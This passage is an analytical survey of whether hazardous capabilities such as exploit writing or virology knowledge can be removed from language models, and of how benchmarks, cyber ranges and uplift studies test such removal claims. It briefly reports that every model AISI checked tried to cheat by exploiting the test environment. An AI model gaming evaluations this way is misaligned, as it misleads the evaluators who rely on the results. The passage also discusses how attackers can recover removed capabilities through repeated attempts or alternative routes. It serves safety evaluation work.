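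With three independent attempts, however, the altered model's chance of producing at least one working exploit is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 0.79, which is slightly better than the original's chance in one attempt. The original would reach about 0.99 in three attempts, so the unlearning still makes a difference, but a persistent attacker can make up for much of it. If the attacker can check each step before going on, and try each up to three times, the chance with the altered model rises to about 0.87. Repeated attempts improve the attacker's chances unless some necessary step always fails.

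This example makes the simplifying assumption that steps are independent of each other, and that attempts are too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats multiplying the success rates of steps as only a baseline, because a model may recover from an error and success at one step may depend on what happened at another. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found some support for multiplying success rates in data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents (models that carry out tasks through tools). On METR's 170 tasks, success fell with task length roughly as if an agent faced a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, as it would in a chain of necessary steps.

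Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish this, because averaging over tasks with different constant risks can produce the same curve.

Dependence between attempts matters more for removal. Suppose the 0.41 is an average, and the altered model always succeeds on 41% of flaws and never on the rest. Three attempts would then achieve no more than one. Actual results seem to lie between this case and full independence. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all the runs succeeded or all failed in 83% of sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, an Opus model from Anthropic made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. It passed six tasks every time and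 failed eight every time.

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) expresses this kind of dependence as a smaller "effective number of independent trials". If three attempts at the exploit are equivalent to only two independent ones, the chance of success is about 0.65 instead of 0.79.

An average over tasks can also hide how much repeated attempts raise the chance of success on some of them. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines repeated attempts at mathematical problems and at jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's refusals. For any single problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with more attempts. The average of that chance over all problems or prompts shrinks much more slowly, because a few have a very low success rate per attempt. An attacker who can choose the target will avoid those few.

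The result changes again if the model has another way to do the weakened step. A model that cannot find the flaw by reading the code could compare the old version of the program with the corrected one and see which lines changed. Suppose this works 80% of the time when reading the code fails. The model then finds the flaw with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, and completes the whole exploit in a single attempt with probability 0.73. Even if the developer entirely removes the model's ability to find the flaw by reading the code, the probability of completing the exploit is still 0.95⁴ × 0.8, or about 0.65. The developer has to remove every route to the step, or something that all of them need.

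### Rebuilding a removed capability

Barez and colleagues argue more broadly against relying on unlearning to control capabilities. They say a fact tends to be localised in a model, while a capability combines many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields. The developer keeps many of these pieces because they are harmless and useful, and a model that can combine them may regain the capability. A model that has lost one way to synthesise a dangerous chemical might also find another that is harder to detect. They conclude that removal has to match the granularity of the model's knowledge.

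Barez and colleagues ran no experiments, and their argument works better for some capabilities than for others. It holds if general skills are enough for the task and the developer has removed only examples of that task. Writing an exploit for a published flaw may be such a case, because the notice gives the specific facts and much of the remaining work is reading code and debugging. Filtering out security literature, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, would leave many of these skills in place. After unlearning, a model may even keep some skills it learned from the removed text, since the derived capabilities that Yoon and colleagues describe include reasoning skills and habits of tool use.

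The argument also goes through if the missing fact follows from facts that the model keeps. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that has unlearned that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If it still knows that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, anyone who extracts those two facts can deduce the third under the family rules in their test. Let *K* be the facts that the model knew, *U* those that unlearning removed and *R* a set of rules of inference. Wu and colleagues call a fact *f* deeply unlearned if

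f ∉ Ω(K \ U, R),

where Ω stands for everything that follows from the remaining facts by those rules.

Researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and tested four unlearning methods on four models. The methods could remove a single fact, but they either left other facts from which it could be deduced or also removed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, found a similar trade-off in two newer models, using facts about *Harry Potter* characters. They scored each unlearning method from 0 to 1 by how much it weakened the chains of facts that led back to the 100 targets. They also checked whether the model's answers about nearby facts stayed the same. The table gives their results for one method on Google's Gemma4-31B-Base.

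| What the researchers removed | Weakening of the chains | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and a small set of facts chosen to break every chain found | 0.58 | 84% |

Choosing the supporting facts carefully preserves most of the nearby knowledge but weakens the forgetting. On the other model, Qwen3.5-27B, the average score for careful selection fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. A whole knowledge domain would contain far more than 200 targets.

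These scores measure whether the supporting facts survive, not whether the model would put them together unprompted. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) provides evidence that models can do this. Researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. Filtering out every document that states a fact may therefore not be enough if hints to it are scattered through the rest of the data.

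The argument fails when a task needs a fact that nothing else implies. In the data of Wu and colleagues, one invented person was born in 1908, which cannot be inferred from family relationships. Passwords and experimental results that theory cannot predict are also facts of this kind. If the model has lost every trace of such a fact, general skill will not recover it. The user might still supply it in the prompt, or the model might find it with tools. For example, a model with a debugger and a copy of the target program can look up where the program keeps its data. Removing facts therefore works best when they are hard both to infer and to obtain, such as unpublished details that only laboratory work could establish.

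A model may also have every skill a task requires and still be unable to combine them. The largest Llama 2 model, for example, usually failed to combine three familiar skills. But if Arora and Goyal are right, models get better at combining skills as they grow, so this limitation offers less protection in larger models. A developer could filter the same documents out of the training data for a model and its larger successor, and the claim to have removed a capability could be true only of the smaller model.

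## What benchmark scores show about how capabilities group together

Formal models of skill composition start from a list of skills, which nobody has for a real language model. Researchers do have scores from hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks. If models that debug well also write exploits well, the two abilities might be part of the same capability, and a developer might have to remove both or neither. Researchers look for groups of related abilities with two methods from human intelligence testing, factor analysis and item response theory.

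The largest recent studies mostly find one general ability behind the differences between models. Developers may still be able to remove abilities separately, because abilities that vary together across many models may be separate inside each one.

### Factor analysis on a small table

Suppose that five models take four tests, with these invented percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Virology | Chemistry | Debugging | Exploit writing |
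|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 41 | 23 | 11 |
| B | 42 | 30 | 40 | 38 |
| C | 42 | 42 | 64 | 42 |
| D | 50 | 62 | 60 | 58 |
| E | 81 | 75 | 63 | 51 |

The first step is to measure the correlation between scores on each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means they show no linear trend. Here virology and chemistry correlate at 0.86, debugging and exploit writing correlate at 0.89, and each science test correlates with each code test at 0.60.

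Factor analysis tries to reproduce these correlations from a few hidden quantities, called factors. With one factor, a model's score on test *j*, after rescaling so that all tests have the same average and spread, is

zⱼ = λⱼ f + eⱼ

where f is the model's level on the factor, λⱼ is the test's loading (how strongly it depends on the factor) and eⱼ is whatever is peculiar to that test. If the peculiar parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. A loading of 0.77 on every test therefore gives about 0.6 for every pair. This is right for science with code but too low for virology with chemistry and for debugging with exploits. A second factor that separates science from code makes up the difference.

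Whether to count one ability or two depends on the rule for keeping factors. In principal component analysis, a related method that doesn't set aside what is peculiar to each test, the first dimension captures 77% of the variation in this table and the second 17%. A common rule is to keep a dimension only if it captures more than one test's share of the variation, which is 25% here, so only the first would be kept. Parallel analysis, a stricter rule, keeps a dimension only if it is larger than random numbers in a table of the same shape would usually produce. The researcher then uses judgment to name each factor after the tests that load on it.

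### Item response theory

Item response theory works with single questions instead of percentages. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when the question's difficulty equals the model's ability. If all the flaws in the exploit test have difficulty 0, Model A's 11% success rate corresponds to an ability of −2.09, and Model D's 58% to 0.32. On a harder flaw, with difficulty 1, the formula predicts success rates of 4% for Model A and 34% for Model D. In practice the difficulties are unknown too, so software estimates them together with the abilities, choosing the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable.

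Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a version of this method to put models on a single scale of general capability, and government testers use it for cyber scores. A single scale is a poor basis for a removal claim. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the scale and still be very capable in its field.

The method can also test whether two benchmarks measure the same ability. The researcher hides some of the answers and fits the rest twice, first with one ability score per model across both benchmarks, then with a separate score per model for each benchmark. The researcher then checks which version better predicts the hidden answers.

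### One general ability, or several

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran this check on data from 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they excluded as unreliable or too easy to distinguish between models. They scored predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Treating knowledge and reasoning as separate abilities raised the score by only 0.011 on average, less than the 0.016 gained by separating one reasoning benchmark from another. By contrast, separating refusal of harmful requests from refusal of harmless ones raised it by 0.062.

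They also found that the format of a test can matter more than its subject. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, pairs graded by a language model were more likely to rank models alike than pairs that tested the same concept. Two tests of a removed capability may therefore agree partly because they share a format.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard with 421 model configurations (one model at two reasoning settings counts twice) and 12 benchmarks. Only 96 configurations had all 12 scores. Parallel analysis supported keeping one factor, and when Zhu extracted three anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. The four benchmarks that imitate paid work did not form a separate factor. Three factors predicted scores on a held-out work benchmark slightly better than a plain average of the other scores did, explaining 81%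 of the variation instead of 77%. This is weak evidence of further structure, because the plain average did better under some prediction methods, though not the best-fitting ones.

Other data look similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports a 2026 analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

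Earlier studies counted more abilities. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, which the researchers named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors together explained 82% of the variation, though the statistical fit was poor, as the researchers expected with so few models. Some tasks loaded on unexpected factors. A test of social bias loaded almost entirely on reasoning, and Desai and colleagues later found the same test closer to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks.

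Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 models that had only been pretrained. One component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. They interpreted the three as general capability, reasoning and programming. Maimon and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, split such broad abilities further and, by Zhu's account, found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

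These counts differ partly because the researchers used different rules for keeping factors. The ADeLe Team, which develops a rival method, adds that the models and tests keep changing. Factor analysis relies on differences between models, so it can't find an ability that every model in a sample has or that none has. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) therefore treats the number of dimensions visible in scores as a lower limit on the true number.

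*BenchScope* (2026) examined which problems 134 AI agents solved in SWE-bench Verified, a single programming benchmark, and found that the agents' results differed along up to about eight dimensions. A developer who sees only the overall score might treat "coding" as one capability when the problem-by-problem results suggest several.

### Rating what each question demands

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, starts from what questions demand rather than from differences between models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for these demands, each from 0 to 5+. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how long it takes. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample,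 its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, where level 4 means undergraduate knowledge and level 5 means graduate knowledge. Unlike a factor score, which might change when researchers test other models, this figure stays the same. Researchers can also use ability levels to explain a failure. If a model's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low.

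The ADeLe Team also used the scales to compare what 14 benchmarks measure with what their designers said they measure. Nine showed no overlap, and a chemistry benchmark showed only 25% because its questions also required other abilities. A low score on such a test would be weak evidence that a developer had removed a model's chemistry capability.

ADeLe could mislead a developer about which capability a removal affected. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes the flaw responsible. Suppose a question demands level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science, and a model is at level 6 in formal science but level 1 in natural science. The model will probably fail because it doesn't know enough natural science, but the scoring method counts the failure against formal science and leaves the question out of the natural science estimate. If a developer filtered out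 biology, part of the loss could therefore appear as a lower score in formal science.

### Taxonomies from data and from experts

Experts created ADeLe's categories by extending an existing taxonomy based on research into human, animal and artificial intelligence. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) likewise adapted ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence. *RepBench* (2026) instead grouped the stated aims of 13,427 papers about benchmarks, so its categories reflect what researchers say they test.

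| Taxonomy | Categories | Who or what drew the lines | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 3 | Factor analysis; researchers chose the names | Understand models and shorten benchmarks |
| Ruan and colleagues | 3 | Principal component analysis | Predict the performance of other models |
| Maimon and colleagues | 8 | Factor analysis | Make evaluation more practical |
| *RepBench* | 182, in 13 families | Automated grouping of stated aims, which a language model audited | Map what benchmarks are meant to measure |
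| Kim and colleagues | 10 | Researchers, from a theory of human intelligence | Find which abilities a benchmark needs |
| Zhou and colleagues | 18 | Researchers, from an earlier taxonomy | Explain and predict success on new tasks |

The factors in these studies are far too broad for deciding what to delete from a model, since few customers would want one without reasoning. None of the researchers was making that decision. Even ADeLe groups virology with the rest of natural science, and computer science with mathematics and logic. It also has no scale for tool use, because all its questions are text that models answer without tools.

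A taxonomy's success at prediction doesn't show that its categories match separate parts of a model. The ADeLe Team compared its scales with a different set from the OECD and concluded that the choice of categories matters little if researchers build good predictive models from them. If several taxonomies predict equally well, their predictive success can't show which one has categories that a developer could remove separately.

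### From scores to removal

Suppose each score in the invented table depends on the model's size and on how much of its training data covered the subject. Larger models do better at everything, which is why virology and exploit writing correlate at 0.60. If Model E's developer had left the virology papers out of the training data, the model's virology score would be lower and its exploit score would still be 51. Suppose instead that both tests rely on one mechanism, which works better in some models than in others. The table could be the same, but disabling the mechanism would lower both scores.

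There is good evidence that common causes produce much of the correlation in real data. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each model family, general capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. In Zhu's data, the main factor closely tracked release date. Adjusting for date cut that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error included no drop at all. Zhu modelled this step on *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), in which adjusting another leaderboard's scores for model size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation could come from shared mechanisms or from unmeasured causes, such as similar training data.

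A low correlation between scores is also unreliable evidence that two abilities are separate. If every model in a sample could debug equally well, debugging would show no correlation with exploit writing, and the exploit scores might vary only with knowledge of security. Removing the ability to debug could still ruin exploit writing, but the scores wouldn't show this because no model in the sample lacked that ability.

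Scores are still useful to a developer choosing a unit. Tests that correlate strongly with the target are good candidates for checking side effects. Scores can also help show whether a removal was specific. In the invented table, the best-fit line for predicting exploit scores from debugging scores gives an exploit score of 49% for a model that scores 60% on debugging, and all five models are within 11 points of the line. If a filtered model scored 60% on debugging and 20% on exploits, it would have lost something besides general coding ability. The gap wouldn't show whether the developer had removed the capability or suppressed it.

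Finding out whether a model can lose one ability and keep another requires changing the model and testing both abilities. Kim and colleagues did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. For each of ten abilities, they used a set of 2,000 questions to find the weights that mattered most to the answers. They then set about 1% of the weights in one type of layer to zero and ran ten benchmarks on the altered model.

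Most benchmarks drew on several abilities. In nearly every case, removing the weights for one ability lowered scores on a set of basic programming problems. On a test of school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77.3% to 74.2% when the weights for quantitative reasoning were removed. Removing the weights for recalling details from a passage, which looks like a different ability, lowered the score about as much, to 73.5%.

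The method of cutting also matters. When the researchers zeroed the same share of weights in every layer, the mathematics score fell to about 10% for both abilities, and the model began to produce repetitive, incoherent text. A tester who saw only the mathematics score might have concluded that the developer had removed mathematics, when in fact the cut had broken the model's ability to write.

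## What unit each dangerous-capability test measures

Developers and government institutes judge whether a model has a dangerous capability using tests that each target one danger, such as biological weapons or computer attacks. These tests measure very different things, so two of them can support opposite conclusions about the same model.

| Kind of test | One item | What counts as success | Closest unit |
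|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | A multiple-choice question on a hazardous field | Picking the right option | Knowledge domain |
| Troubleshooting questions | A laboratory problem with several statements to judge | Selecting every correct statement and no others | Knowledge domain, with some skill |
| Exploit benchmark | One real flaw in a program | Each milestone on the way to a working exploit | Task |
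| Cyber range | A simulated network to break into | Each step of a long attack, or all of them | Task, with tool use |
| Uplift study | A person working with or without a model | People with the model doing better | None, since the result depends on the person too |

None of these tests measures intent. Most score a refusal as a wrong answer or a failed attempt, so a model that declines to help can look like one that doesn't know how.

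### Questions about hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions that researchers use to test methods of removing hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, describes a version with 3,668 questions, of which 1,987 cover cybersecurity, 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry.

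The questions test proxies for hazardous knowledge, because a public test of real weapons knowledge would help attackers. They cover facts that lead up to that knowledge, are closely related to it or form one component of it, and specialists removed anything sensitive. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They don't treat a high score as proof of danger, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary steps.

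They checked the proxy against 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, scored 65.5% on the public biology questions before unlearning and 29.3% after. Its scores on the private questions were similar both times, so the public questions seem to be a fair guide to more dangerous ones. But the private questions were also multiple-choice, so the check provides little evidence about whether the model could carry out a task.

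WMDP also measures more than one unit. In Li and colleagues' breakdown, 1,090 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions involve reading program code or network traffic, which takes skill as well as knowledge. If unlearning lowers the cybersecurity score, the model may have lost security facts, some of its ability to read code, or both.

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is closer to practical work. It covers troubleshooting for experiments with real samples, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The July 2026 version has 279 questions, 107 of which need no images. Each question presents four to ten statements, and the test excludes explicitly hazardous material.

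Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for 13 open-weight models on the 107 text-only questions. GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, Reflection's model Beam scored 52%, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 50.5%, while human experts scored 21.1%. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. Their lead over the experts is much too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Reflection AI cautions that the test doesn't measure success in a laboratory or how much a model improves a user's work.

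Models can rank differently on closely related subjects. On 200 questions about general molecular biology, Kimi K3 came first with 59.3% and Beam eighth with 48.5%. On 100 questions about human pathogens, Beam came first with 61%. A developer who used the general test to check a claim about pathogens would have placed Beam in the lower half of the group.

### How the format changes the score

With four options, a model that knows nothing should get about 25%. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is

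*k* + (1 − *k*) / 4.

By this formula, the share of biology questions Zephyr could answer without guessing fell from about 54% before unlearning to 6% afterward. The formula assumes that guesses are spread evenly across the options. If the wrong options are often shorter or less plausible than the right one, a model can rule some out without any knowledge of the subject. A model that could always rule out two options would score 50% with no relevant knowledge, and a tester might wrongly conclude that a complete removal had failed. One remedy is to show the model only the options and see how often it still picks the right one.

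A score far below 25% should also worry a tester. On 1,273 questions, random guessing would score between 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time. A model that scored 10% would almost certainly be identifying many right answers and choosing other options.

Random guessing is much less likely to succeed on the Virology Capabilities Test. A model that marked each of ten statements true or false at random would have one chance in 1,024 of getting them all right. But all-or-nothing marking exaggerates losses in accuracy. Suppose a question has six statements and a model judges each correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would get 0.9⁶, or 53%, of such questions right. If unlearning lowered its accuracy on single statements to 80%, its score would fall by about half, to 26%, but someone who asked about one statement at a time would still get a correct answer four times out of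 five.

Refusals and software faults can lower scores too. On a separate test of advanced biology, Reflection AI found that Beam refused 4.9% of questions and that excluding refusals raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%. On the virology questions, refusals counted as errors. Some models also copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the scoring software treat the answers as missing. Reflection AI corrected for this to avoid underestimating the models.

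### Milestones toward an exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a description, the vendor's fix, the source code and debugging tools. It has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool action. The benchmark divides progress into 16 milestones, called flags, in five tiers. Automatic checks use random values that change every time, so a model cannot pass merely by claiming success.

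Each model tried each flaw three times, and a flag counted if the model reached it on any try. For three of the nine models, the table gives the number of flaws on which each model reached each level without coaching. Mythos Preview was an unreleased Anthropic model at the time, GPT-5.5 is from OpenAI, and Kimi K2.6 is an earlier Moonshot model.

| What the model showed | Flags | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
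|---|---|---|---|---|
| It ran the affected code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| It triggered the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 16 |
| It gained limited control of V8's memory | 4 | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| It got past V8's internal barrier | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| It redirected the program | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| It ran code of its own choosing | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The last row, which security researchers call arbitrary code execution, is what most people would mean by a working exploit, but it accounts for only one flag in 16. A model that reached every other flag on every flaw would score 94% without producing a working exploit. A model that triggered every flaw and got no further would score 31%. The first two flags are easy to reach because the vendor's correction shows the model where the affected code is.

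### Long attacks on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs short cybersecurity tasks and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks containing a planned route for an attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the short tasks test particular skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model succeeds if it steals data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. TechInformed points out that the steps are not equal units of work, since later ones take longer and require more specialist knowledge.

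Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished in six of ten. A statement that one version of a model lacks a capability may therefore be false for the next version, even if both have the same name.

A failure on a range is hard to attribute to one missing ability. The first version of Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a range about industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the range The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a model may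 stall because it lacks the security skill for a step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. If a developer filtered out security material and the model then stalled, the developer would have the same difficulty telling which was the cause.

### How much effort the tester puts in

An elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better prompting, better tools or more time. In tests of agents, much of the gap comes from the limit on how many tokens the model may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the short cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising one recent model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the tasks it could complete 80% of the time from about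 40 minutes to about four hours of expert work.

AISI concludes that if a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability. To claim removal, a developer needs an upper bound, so it should keep increasing the budget until the score levels off. This matters most for tasks such as exploit writing, where the model can check its own work. On a health benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, and scores on biology knowledge questions may behave similarly.

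Test results also depend on the software used to run the model. When Lee and Brumley had a program remind models to submit their work and keep going, GPT-5.5 gained limited control of V8's memory on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. GPT-5.5 never ran code of its own choosing in the standard setup, but it did so on one flaw when it used OpenAI's coding tool, which is freely available. A tester who used only the standard setup would have recorded that GPT-5.5 could not do this at all.

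Tests can also overstate what a model can do. Every model that AISI checked for cheating tried to cheat, for instance by exploiting the test environment instead of doing the task. Testers therefore need to check a surprising success before counting it against a removal claim.

### Three verdicts on Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and announced that its weights would follow by July 27. On July 23, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, published a joint preliminary evaluation of the model's ability to attack computers. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws tested, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives more exact overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for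 the leading US models.

UK AISI and CAISI do not define what Kimi K3's score of 32% measures. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, the score is the average share of flags that a model reaches, according to Epoch AI. If the institutes used the same measure, Kimi K3 reached an average of about five of 16 flags per flaw. A model would get that score by triggering every flaw and then stopping, so 32% would not mean that a third of Kimi K3's exploits worked.

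On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, so the other nine stopped at about step 15 on average. Whether Kimi K3 "lacks the capability" depends on which of these results the developer counts.

| What the claim denies | Kimi K3's result | Does the denial hold? |
|---|---|---|
| It can run its own code through a V8 flaw | 0 of 41 flaws | Yes, in this setup |
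| It can make progress toward a V8 exploit | 32% overall | No |
| It gets through the whole network on average | Step 17 of 32 | Yes |
| It can get through the whole network at least once in ten tries | 1 of 10 attempts | No |
| It gets through the whole network in most attempts | 1 of 10 attempts | Yes |

The institutes emphasised Kimi K3's best attempt, concluding that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The best attempt is the right result to emphasise when an attacker can try repeatedly. Testers often report it as pass@k, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. Kimi K3's pass@10 on this one range is 100%, even though only 10% of its attempts succeeded. Retrying can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a full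 run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46.

Reliability still matters if failure has consequences. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alerts did not count against the model. In a defended network, the nine failures might have exposed the attacker before the success. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

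The result of zero in 41 is also uncertain. If the 41 flaws were a random sample of similar flaws, Kimi K3 could still exploit up to about 7% of all such flaws. The institutes ran a limited set of tests because of how the model was hosted, and other software might have brought out more capability, as it did for GPT-5.5. Separate testing gave a similar result, however. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports meaningful progress but no verified solutions on FrontierCyber, a harder set of challenges.

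Both sets of results can be true because V8 is one of the most heavily protected programs in common use, whereas the simulated network was built to be vulnerable. The evidence so far fits the claim that Kimi K3 cannot write working exploits for a modern browser, but the broader claim that it cannot hack would be false.

The comparison with US models also depends on what counts as the model. UK AISI / CAISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which are active in the public versions, so the scores measure what the models can do without them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on an overall scale of cyber capability, using a method inspired by item response theory, but they based its position on ExploitBench alone, while they used more kinds of task to place the other models.

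### What people achieve with a model

Kimi K3 often stopped partway to an exploit, and a skilled person might be able to finish from there. Uplift studies address this by testing people. Researchers give two similar groups the same task, let one use the model and the other use ordinary resources such as web search, and compare how many people in each group succeed.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a 4.16-fold uplift for novices doing biology work on computers and cautions that such measurements have limits. The ratio doesn't show how many people succeeded. A rise from 5% to 21% and one from 20% to 83% are both about 4.16-fold, but the second would be far more alarming. Success on a computer also doesn't show that the same people could do the laboratory work.

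A developer who wants to support a removal claim this way needs to compare three groups, one using the original model, one using the altered model and one using no model. If the capability has been removed, people using the altered model should do no better than people using no model. Small studies are bad at establishing this. If 10% of people succeed without a model and 20% with one, a study needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With 30 people in each group, finding no significant uplift would be weak evidence that there was none.

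Measured uplift also depends on who participates. A novice may not know what to ask, while someone who lacks a single detail, like the user in the example from Bogen and colleagues, could gain a great deal from one answer. And because uplift is measured against other resources, a model can have the capability but provide no uplift if web search already gives people everything they need.

Reflection AI makes a similar comparison in its safety ratings. It rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", although the model outscored the human reference on the virology and pathogen tests. The rating means that Beam doesn't materially add to the threat beyond comparable open-weight models, not that it lacks the knowledge tested. That may still be a reasonable basis for releasing it.

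### When a low knowledge score is good evidence

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that lower scores on WMDP do not show that a developer has removed hazardous capabilities completely or robustly. A knowledge test can support the claim that a model cannot do a task only if the task requires the tested knowledge and the model has no other way to get it. ExploitBench gives the model the vendor's fix and the source code, so a model that scores at chance on WMDP's cybersecurity questions could still trigger a flaw by reading them.

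The inference is stronger for laboratory work that depends on unpublished details, which neither the user nor the model can look up. For such work, a low score on a test of practical troubleshooting would be more informative than a low score on WMDP, because its questions are closer to the work.

The tester also has to rule out other reasons for the low score. The score should stay low when the model answers in its own words, when the questions are private, and after serious elicitation, including some fine-tuning. The model should still do well on harmless questions in the same format, since otherwise it may have lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. A model that passes all these checks probably lacks the knowledge, so the claim that it can't do a task that depends on that knowledge is well supported.

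A low score from an ordinary model is useful evidence even without a detailed account of what the task requires, because knowledge and practical ability tend to rise together as models improve. Filtering and unlearning can reduce one without reducing the other, so a filtered model may be better at the task than an ordinary model with the same low score.

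## Experiments that remove a subject from the training data

Researchers can measure what else a model loses when a subject is removed from its training data by training it twice, once on all the data and once on data filtered to exclude the subject. If everything else stays the same, any difference between the two models comes from the missing text. Three studies since 2025 describe such experiments in detail. In all three, the researchers in practice remove whatever the filter labels, which can be broader or narrower than the subject they name.

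### A blocklist and a classifier

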